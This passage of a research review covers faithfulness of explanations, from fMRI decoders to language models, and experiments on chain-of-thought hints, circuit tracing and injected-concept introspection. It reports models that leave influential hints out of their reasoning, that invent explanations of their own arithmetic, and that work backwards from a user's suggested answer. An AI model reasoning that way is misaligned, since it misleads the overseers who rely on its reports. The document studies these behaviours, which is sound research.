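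On 1,462 new problems, the trained model's mean squared error was 0.0148, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points. The mean squared error was 0.0144 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.0155 with Centaur-style fine-tuning, and these differences could be due to chance. The reasoning therefore did not clearly reduce accuracy, although training the model to reason took much more computation. The most common ideas in the reasoning were calculating average payoffs and risk aversion, each making up roughly a third of the separate thoughts.

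Zhu and colleagues then replaced the human data with artificial choices that always favoured the option with the higher average payoff. The model's reasoning soon concentrated on computing and comparing those payoffs, so it was not just repeating the same psychological explanations regardless of the data. But it still occasionally mentioned risk aversion, which is plausible in people but was absent from the artificial choices. The researchers suspect this happened because the prompt still suggested that people had made the choices.

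They also tried a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. It failed to calculate and compare average payoffs in its reasoning, and it predicted people's choices less well than when it was fine-tuned without reasoning. The version without reasoning did about as well as the larger model. Evidently, a network can learn to predict these choices even if it cannot write a sensible account of them.

Even a faithful account from the larger model would describe how it predicts a crowd's choices, because the data give only the share of people who chose each option. A share of 71% could mean that 71 people in 100 always take the gamble, or that everyone takes it 71% of the time. Reasoning that predicts the share correctly could therefore be wrong about every individual. Zhu and colleagues add that this kind of training mostly draws out theories the model has already learned. They doubt that a model trained on text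 from before prospect theory, the leading psychological account of risky choice, would have discovered it.

The purpose of an explanation also affects what training should reward. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a simulator on about 21,000 human decisions, then using it to reward a language model for explanations that should help people decide well. This training makes explanations more useful but doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions of anyone's thinking.

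### Classifiers that read mental states from brain scans

Brain-scan classifiers start from the other end. They receive a map of brain activity and have to identify what the person was doing or experiencing. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, trained deep networks on three sets of functional MRI scans, which measure changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity:

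- scans of 58 people who either felt heat on the forearm or thought about a romantic rejection, which the networks distinguished with 89.3% accuracy
- scans of 44 people moving their tongue, a hand or a foot, with five categories and 96.2% accuracy
- scans of 44 people looking at faces, places, tools or body parts, with 77.8% accuracy

The "mental states" in this research are experimental conditions. A scan is labeled "faces" because the person was looking at faces, whatever else they were thinking about.

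Neuroscientists use heat maps to see which parts of the brain such a network relies on. Thomas and colleagues compared nine methods of making them. Sensitivity methods measure how much the network's output would change if the activity at one point changed slightly. Most of the others estimate how much each point contributed to the output, often by comparing the scan with a neutral one.

The team measured faithfulness by setting activity to zero at the points that a map ranked highest. They erased more and more of the scan this way, up to half, and recorded when the network's accuracy first fell to chance. They considered a method more faithful if this happened earlier.

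They also measured how closely each map agreed with a standard statistical analysis of the same scans, which tests each point separately for a link with the condition, and with a map predicted from 13,459 published brain-imaging papers. In an earlier version, *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022) called this agreement "biological plausibility". It measures a match with other findings, unlike plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

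| Methods | Agrees with other evidence | Faithful | Depends on the trained network and its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Analysis, Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCam | yes | no | yes |
| SmoothGrad | yes | no | no |
| DeepLift SHAP | no | yes | yes |
| DeepLift, Integrated Gradients, InputXGradient, layer-wise relevance propagation | no | yes | no |

"Yes" means a method did comparatively well. No method did well on both agreement and faithfulness. For the last column, the team checked whether a method's maps changed when they gave the network random weights or trained it on shuffled labels. A map that barely changes cannot reveal much about what the network learned. Results in this column are relative to DeepLift, so a "no" does not mean the method failed outright.

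### Why a faithful map can look wrong

Suppose a network receives activity from three points in the brain, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and computes its score for "face" as 3x₁ + 3x₂. In a typical face scan the activity is 1, 0.1 and 1, and in non-face scans it is zero. A standard analysis tests each point separately and links all three to faces. A sensitivity map assigns them 3, 3 and 0, highlighting the first two equally. A contribution map assigns them 3, 0.3 and 0, highlighting mainly the first. Erasing the first point lowers the score from 3.3 to 0.3, while erasing only the second lowers it to 3.

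The contribution map best predicts what happens when someone erases a point, and it agrees least with the standard analysis. The third point is active whenever the first one is, so the network can do without it. Thomas and colleagues explain their results similarly. Activity in a brain scan is highly correlated across large clusters of points, so a network may need only a few of them. In scans of people viewing faces, most methods highlighted a region known to respond to faces, but mainly the sensitivity methods also highlighted the other areas found by the standard analysis.

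The faithfulness test also suits some methods better than others, because it sets activity to zero and several of the methods that did well roughly estimate the effect of doing that. InputXGradient, which scored as faithful, differs from Gradient Analysis, which did not, mainly because it multiplies the sensitivity at each point by the activity there. A sensitivity map can still be correct about the effect of a small change. Erasing points also creates scans unlike those of any real brain. Thomas and colleagues note that accuracy sometimes fell below chance, perhaps because the erased scans consistently resembled the wrong condition.

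Thomas and colleagues recommend DeepLift SHAP, or a similar method, for finding out how a network decides, and sensitivity methods for studying the brain itself. They also warn that a network trained to recognise patients with a disease might do so from how much the patients move their heads in the scanner. The second recommendation therefore needs some care, because a researcher who chooses a method for its agreement with established neuroscience could easily miss that the network relies on head movement.

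## Language models describing their own computations

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly answers 95 when asked "What is 36+59?" If a user then asks how it got the answer, it says that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is a valid way to add the numbers, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the model's computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found that it had used a different method.

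### Two paths to 95

The network adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the pair feature then activates one for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

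Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in the conversation where the model was asked about its method. They found the same features, so the model had not switched to carrying for that occasion. They think its explanation doesn't match its computation because it learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas training shapes its arithmetic only by whether the answer is right. Nisbett and Wilson similarly argued that people explain a judgement by reporting what would plausibly cause it.

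The model's explanation sounds like an expert's but doesn't accurately describe its computation. It is partly right, since one path does combine the 6 and the 9, but nothing in the trace corresponds to carrying. This is one exchange about one sum, so it shows that such confabulation happens but not how often.

### How the tracing works

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Attention layers move information between tokens, and blocks of units called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token. A single MLP unit often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore built a substitute model with more readable parts:

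1. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLPs from a small number of features, much as a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.
2. For the prompt under study, they copied the original model's attention patterns and added a correction wherever the substitute's MLP output differed from the original's. On that prompt, the two models then give identical outputs.
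3. They drew an arrow from one feature to another for each direct contribution. A contribution is the strength of the earlier feature multiplied by a weight, so a feature with strength 2 and weight 1.5 contributes 3. The contributions to a feature add up, as in Gallant's network.
4. They discarded the least influential features. This typically removes about 90% of them and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. Finally, they named the remaining features and grouped similar ones by hand.

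The result is an attribution graph. The corrections guarantee that the outputs in step 2 are identical, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Without corrections, the largest substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only about 50% of test cases. Nobody can interpret the corrections, and the graph does not show why attention moved information from one token to another. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes.

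Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that such a graph explains the substitute, and applies to the original only if the two work alike. Matching outputs alone can't settle this. Ameisen and colleagues accept the point and treat each graph as a hypothesis, which they test by changing features in the original model. For 36 + 59, they reversed the sign of one group of features at a time:

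- Reversing the "ends in 6" features suppressed the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The model answered 98.
- Reversing the "ends in 9" features had a similar effect on the paths, and the model answered 91.
- Reversing the features for the rough size of either number disrupted the size path and left the last-digit path alone.

These results support the claim that the model uses two largely separate paths, but they give less support to the details. The answer 98 has the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the remaining 9 had replaced the 6, but by the same logic the other answer would be 92, not 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

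Šekrst and Geld concede that this check is partly independent of the substitute, because a misleading graph would tend to predict effects that the original model doesn't show. They still worry that the features being changed come from the substitute.

The labels also need testing on varied text. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also strong in some academic citations, where no sum is written. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which started around 1960, and the next token is the year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year became 1998. Someone who had looked only at sums might have called the original feature an "arithmetic problem" feature, but the more specific label correctly predicts what it does in a citation.

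### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this text is faithful, researchers add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. In one test from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), every multiple-choice example in the prompt listed the correct answer first. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models followed the pattern but generally justified their answers on other grounds, like the shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings mattered.

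Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 models with publicly available weights and 498 exam questions. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was added. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint.

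| What the hint said | Influential cases | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

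The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained little of the variation. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that exerted social pressure and most likely to acknowledge hints that involved breaking rules.

The rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A second scoring method, which counted matching keywords before consulting other language models, raised the overall rate to 82.6% and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 68.3% to 98.9%. Keyword matching probably overstates faithfulness, because reasoning can mention a professor without acknowledging that the professor's opinion decided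 the answer.

Conversely, Young may have counted some faithful reasoning as unfaithful. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, so a model may sometimes have switched to the suggested answer for a reason unrelated to the hint, and been right to leave the hint out of its reasoning. Repeated runs would show how often models switched for unrelated reasons.

Young also searched the models' final answers for hint-related keywords and found them in only 28.6%, compared with about 87.5% of the reasoning texts. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were zero and 93%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one answer, and a short reply to that request would normally leave out the reasons. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer learns much less about the hint.

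Tracing can show how a hint affects the reasoning itself. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply cos(23423) by 5, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't compute that cosine directly. It wrote that the value was 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, and suppressing the features for "4" or for dividing by 5 made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one. In a similar problem, the model needed the square root of 0.64, which it can compute, and it got the root right whatever answer the user suggested.

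### Training models to answer questions about themselves

Perhaps models describe themselves badly because nobody has trained them to do it well. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested this possibility. They kept one model fixed as the target and trained an explainer, either a copy of the target or a different model, to answer three kinds of question about it:

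- *What activates a feature?* The explainer receives a direction in the target's activations and describes the text in which it is strong, for example "city names".
- *What would replacing an activation do?* While the target completes "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replace some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer changes, and to what.
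- *What would removing some of the input do?* The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer predicts the answer without the hint.

For the questions about replacements and removals, the team obtained the correct answers by making each change, running the target, and observing what it did. For the feature questions, the team used labels from Neuronpedia, a public collection. These labels are informed guesses that language models made after seeing examples of text in which each feature was strong.

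A model normally converts each token into a list of numbers before the first layer. To ask about a feature, Li and colleagues replaced one token's numbers with the feature's in a question such as "What does this mean at layer 12?" Qwen3-8B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B also needed a projection to convert the target's numbers into ones they could use.

Training minimised the average of

−log p(E | q)

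where q is the question, E is the reference answer, and p is the probability that the explainer gives to that answer. If the explainer gives the reference answer a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.30, and at 0.5 it falls to 0.69. The formula rewards matching the reference answer, whether or not that answer is true.

### Scoring a description by simulation

It is hard to tell whether a description of a feature is correct without another description to compare it with. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI dealt with this problem in 2023, when they automated the labelling of individual units in GPT-2, an early language model. They scored each label by how well it predicted the unit's activity in text. Li and colleagues used the same idea. A language model called a simulator reads a description and a passage, and estimates how strong the feature should be at each token. The score of a description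 E is then

score(E) = average over passages of corr(true strengths, strengths simulated from E)

where corr is the correlation.

Suppose a feature has strengths 6, 0, 0 and 2 on the words "Paris blooms in spring". The simulator predicts 8, 0, 0 and 0 from the description "city names", which gives a correlation of 0.94 with the actual strengths. It predicts 0, 0, 0 and 8 from "seasons", for a correlation of 0. The description "things to do with France" would also produce 8, 0, 0 and 0, so it would tie with "city names" until the test included a passage about Tokyo or French cheese.

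Bills and colleagues recognised this limit. As Šekrst and Geld recount, the score does not show whether a label describes what a unit does or something correlated with it, and a label that scores well may fail on different text. The score also tests only whether the label predicts when a feature is strong, not whether it predicts what changing the feature would do.

### What the trained explainers achieved

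The main test used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the target. For 1,550 features left out of training, another language model judged how closely each description matched the Neuronpedia label. The simulator scored the same descriptions, along with descriptions of full activations and of differences between two activations, neither of which had appeared in training. All scores in the table are multiplied by 100.

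| Explainer | Match with label | Simulator: features | Simulator: full activations | Simulator: differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prepared projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
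| Qwen3-8B, random projection | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

The nearest-neighbours method finds the most similar feature in the training data and repeats its label. The untrained method prompts an unmodified copy of the target to define the feature, and the table shows the best of five attempts. Training clearly helped, and the explainers did more than look up similar examples.

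The figure of 76.2 measures agreement with labels that are sometimes wrong, so it does not mean that 76% of the descriptions were correct. On the simulator's measure, the explainer scored 45.1, slightly higher than the 43.3 scored by the labels it had learned from. This is possible if the labels contain scattered errors that the explainer did not learn to reproduce. For example, one feature was strong on phrases like "rather than". Its label described technical terms about computation, but the explainer correctly described phrases that indicate comparison or contrast.

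Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. They attributed about 44% of these failures to poor labels, 18% to features that occur too rarely to characterise, 11% to mistakes by the judge, and only about 27% to ordinary mistakes by the explainer. However, this sample could not reveal cases in which the explainer had learned the labels' errors. If the labelling model tends to describe a passage's topic when the feature responds to its grammar, an explainer trained on those labels will learn to do the same, and the judge will give it the top score.

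### Resemblance or privileged access

The feature results do not show privileged access, because Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and similar training, explained the target as well as the target's own copy did on every measure. Li and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of privileged access because the copy did better than Qwen3-8B, scoring more than twice as high on full activations.

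The researchers' analysis suggests why. They found that explainers generally did better the more their activations resembled the target's, and Llama-3-8B's were very similar, at 96.6% on one measure. The 70B model's results also support this explanation. Starting its projection with values already trained to align the two models' activations, rather than with random values, raised its score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Qwen3-8B's projection was started only with random values, so much of its disadvantage could come from difficulty reading the target's activations. That would also explain why it did worse on full activations than the untrained copy of Llama. Testing Qwen3-8B with an already aligned projection would help to separate this difficulty from any deeper advantage of self-description.

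In a repeat of the feature test on Google's Gemma-2-9B, a copy of the model scored 43.5 for agreement with the labels, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. The version Google had further trained to follow instructions scored 57.1, so general skill at answering questions mattered more than being an exact copy.

The other two tasks provide better evidence for an advantage, because in both, each model was the best explainer of itself. The table gives the percentage of answers that were right about both whether the output would change and what it would be.

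| Target | Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

Qwen3-8B did not also do better at explaining Llama, so it is not simply the better explainer. Training made a large difference here too, since an untrained Qwen3-8B got only 5.0% and 8.9% right about itself.

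Still, an explainer can have this advantage without observing any internal state. A copy of Qwen3-8B starts with the same knowledge and habits as the target, so it can predict how the target would answer without a hint by answering the question itself. The replacement task gives more direct evidence. Li and colleagues trained a version of the Qwen3-8B explainer that never received the inserted activation, and it still scored 59.9% on its own model, well above the 54.1% Llama achieved with the activation. Most of the advantage therefore did not come from reading the state the question was about. The team also did not test a close relative of the target on these tasks, although they had done so for features.

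Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense. The target stays fixed while training changes the explainer, so the finished explainer describes the model as it was before training. This hardly matters to someone who needs labels for many features. With only 0.8% of the training features, the Llama explainer reached 71% of its final score for agreement with the labels, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its final score. A copy or close relative of the target can produce descriptions after training on little data, and researchers can check the important ones by intervention.

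### Predicting one's own behaviour

Other researchers have looked for privileged access in models' predictions of their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict properties of its own responses to hypothetical prompts. They then trained a second model on data about the first model's behaviour and asked it to make the same predictions. The first model was more accurate, and the researchers took this as evidence that it used information about itself that was missing from the data.

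Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) reached a negative result when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities that the models assign to those sentences when predicting text. After they accounted for similarity between models, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, models predict similar models better, and every model is most similar to itself. If so, Binder's result does not require a model to have special access to itself, and Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B should score equally, as they did.

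Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different considerations, then asked them in a separate conversation to report the weights. Because the weights were random and the conversation was separate, a model could not guess them from what people usually prefer or look back at its choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that ordinary models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01, whereas the fine-tuned models could report theirs. But Plunkett and colleagues recognise that fine-tuning might have stored a fact about the model's preferences alongside the preferences themselves, which the model could recall without monitoring how it makes a decision.

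A model may also infer a fact about itself from its own text. Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) reported that a model could identify its temperature after writing a sentence. However, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a follow-up in which the model's reports depended on the style of the text rather than the actual temperature. Any reader can judge style, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models'.

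Results from 2026 still disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its answers help another model predict the first model's behaviour. They helped more than explanations written by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which produce none. All the outside explainers came from different families, so a closely related model might have done just as well. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of 12 models on nine benchmarks, argues that what models say about themselves is largely generic.

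In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested predictions about behaviour that arises without planted hints. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. The original names had evidently misled the model.

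An automated system found thousands of such behaviours, edited the prompts and measured the effects. Karvonen and colleagues turned the results into yes-or-no questions and trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Their predictions improved on new cases and on hint experiments, which were not part of their training. The models were nearly as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the conversation.

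To test for privileged access, the team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. In both cases, the outside model did as well as the model itself. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Li and colleagues, who used the same two models and found a clear gap on hints. The gap remained even when the explainer only had to say whether the answer would change, so the extra task of naming the new answer can't fully account for it. The kind of question may explain the difference. A model has a good way to predict the effect of removing a hint, which is to work out its own answer to the exam question, but this may be little use for predicting whether renaming a variable will prevent an error.

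Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write explanations in their own words. These helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because the explanations often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong. A fluent, detailed explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model has observed its own computation. A stricter test would change the model's internal state but not the text, as researchers do when they insert concepts into a model's activations, and then check whether the model's report changes.

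## Whether language models notice concepts inserted into their activations

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran such a test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025). He added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The text was the same with or without the vector, so nobody could tell from it whether a concept had been injected.

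### Lindsey's experiment

1. To derive a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activation at one layer just before the reply. He did the same for many other words and subtracted their average, which left what was particular to bread.
2. A new prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and that some trials would include an injection and others would not.
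3. In the trials with an insertion, he added the vector at the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.
4. He asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

The insertion in step 3 replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the concept's vector and α is the strength. Suppose a layer has two units. "Bread" produces the activation (5, 1) and the other words average (2, 1), so v is (3, 0). If the activation during the question would normally be (1, 4), an insertion at strength 2 changes it to (7, 4).

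Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning that concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

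The model usually didn't report weakly inserted concepts, while strongly inserted ones dominated its reply. With a strong "dust" vector, it described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. Even at moderate strengths, a concept could affect the reply without the model reporting it. After an insertion of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

Opus 4.1 did best with vectors for abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials. The model also needed to be told what to look for. When Lindsey simply asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, insertions raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but it seemed to recognise the concept in only two of 50 replies.

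### When a report counts as introspective

Lindsey sets four criteria for calling a report introspective:

- *Accuracy.* The description of the internal state is correct.
- *Grounding.* The description depends causally on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- *Internality.* The influence does not pass through text that the model has already written.
- *Metacognitive representation.* The model internally registers that it is in the state, and does not merely turn the state into words.

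The internality criterion excludes cases in which a model starts writing about amphitheatres and infers from its own words that something is wrong. This happened with insertions in late layers, and Lindsey did not count those trials as successes. In successful trials, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought before it had written anything about the concept. Up to that point the text was the same as in a trial without an insertion, so the difference in the reply had to come from the activations, which gave the model an advantage over an observer who sees only the conversation.

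The argument shows that the insertion influenced the report, but not how. A vector that made the model more likely to say "yes" to any question would also produce correct reports from the first word. To test this, Lindsey inserted the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. In another version, he invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The model could then mention the inserted concept without claiming to have detected it, but it still reported a detection in 18% of 50 trials.

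The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. If a researcher inserts the concept "love" and asks what the model is thinking about, it may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" only because the vector makes that word likely. Asking whether there is an injected thought is a better test, because the answer "yes" does not name the inserted concept. Lindsey considers this indirect evidence and acknowledges that he did not find the metacognitive representation itself.

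### Making a model accept a word it did not choose

Users can write part of Claude's reply. Lindsey used this to test whether Claude consults its earlier activations when it judges what it meant to say. He showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. When he then asked whether Claude had meant to say that word, it usually called it an accident.

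He then repeated the test with the "bread" vector inserted while the model read the sentence, before the forced word. Opus 4.1 now apologized for the word less often, more often accepted it as intended, and made up reasons for having thought of bread. Vectors for unrelated words did not reduce its apologies as much, and inserting "bread" after the forced word did not reduce them. The model's answer evidently depended on activations from before the word appeared.

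This is grounding without accuracy, since the model had never chosen the word. The result resembles choice blindness, in which people explain a choice they did not make, except that here the researcher also planted evidence of the choice. The vector may instead have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a natural answer. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence exactly, but it could do that and still misjudge what the sentence was about.

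The best layer for this effect was just past the middle of the network, earlier than the best layer for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms.

### Noticing a disturbance without knowing its content

Lindsey's 20% figure combines detecting an insertion with naming the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) measured detection and naming separately in two large models with publicly available weights, using Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 others.

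| Model | Detected an insertion, best layer | Named the concept, best layer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The percentages are averages over several insertion strengths and exclude incoherent replies. The false-alarm counts come from few trials, and zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Qwen detected insertions best at layer 30 but named the concepts best at layer 70. Llama did both best at layer 30, where it named the right concept in about 40% of detections.

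Lederman and Mahowald infer from the wrong guesses that the models detect that something is unusual and then fill in a default answer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the signal behind the detection also carried the concept, a model that missed "bread" should tend to guess something close, such as "cake". Excluding "apple", Qwen's guesses were still more concrete and more positive than the concepts inserted. When simply asked to name a word, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%.

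On this account, correct names come from the vector's ordinary effect on speech, since adding a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread". Three further experiments support this:

- The researchers replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the name of the concept. At one layer, this raised Qwen's correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 percentage points. There were still no false alarms, so the models were not simply reacting to the odd word in the text.
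- When the insertion stopped before Qwen began its reply, detection hardly changed, but it mentioned the right concept much less often with insertions in the middle and later layers.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Correct ones came after about 15 words with insertions at layer 20, and after about 43 at layer 35. This fits a model that says "apple" unless the vector has time to push it towards another word.

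These results strongly suggest that detecting a concept and naming it depend on different processes. They resemble Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who notice an effect and then invent its cause. The results show that these models rarely use the concept when they report a detection, but not that the concept is missing from the activations.

Part of the 53.9% detection rate may reflect a greater willingness to agree with strange claims. At many layers, insertions made Qwen as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore based their later tests on layers where this happened less. Even there, with the strongest insertion at layer 30, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own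 injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a willingness to agree does not explain all of its reports.

### Unusual activations or an unusual prompt

*Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel, tests what the models detect. In Lindsey's design, the trials in which someone changed the model's activations are also the trials in which its state is unusual. The paper separates the two by adding a condition in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept, but nobody changes its activations.

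Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected real insertions with few false alarms, as Claude had. But they also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. They still could not reliably distinguish the two cases when given a third option, that the text had manipulated them. Llama mostly reported an insertion, and Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may simply be sensitive to anything irregular. They add that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations became unusually large. The message would often be right, but the program would not represent its own states in the sense they require for introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) rejects the contrast between introspection and anomaly detection. It holds that detecting an internal change is introspective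 access as long as the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "introspection". The claim "my state is unusual" passes the obsession test as a description of an internal state, because an obsession prompt may well put the model in an unusual state. But the models actually claim that someone inserted a thought, which fails the test.

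### The mechanism in Gemma 3

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects inserted concepts. They used 500 concepts and usually inserted them at layer 37 of 62. Lindsey was one of the advisers.

The model answers "no" by default. A group of features in later layers, which the team calls gates, promotes that answer and is strongest when no concept has been inserted. Soon after an insertion, hundreds of thousands of other features, called evidence carriers, respond to it. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others to more general things such as interjections. The evidence carriers each help a little to suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes".

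Many carriers are necessary because the gates respond to changes in opposite directions. Suppose one carrier has strength e₁ when a vector pushes the activation one way, and another has strength e₂ when a vector pushes it the other way. Let the gate's strength be 10 − 3(e₁ + e₂), and let the model answer "no" while the gate is above 5. With no insertion, the gate is at 10. A push of size 2 in either direction lowers it to 4, and the model reports a thought. A single direction that promoted "yes" would instead make "yes" more likely when pushed one way and less likely when pushed the other. In Gemma, the team found pairs of exactly opposite vectors that both led to detection, so a general push towards "yes" cannot be the whole explanation.

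Interventions support the account of the gates by showing that the model's report depends on them. When the researchers returned the top gates to their normal levels during insertions, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed gate levels into trials with no insertion, the model claimed to detect an injected thought in up to 25.1% of them, so changing the gates alone can produce a false report.

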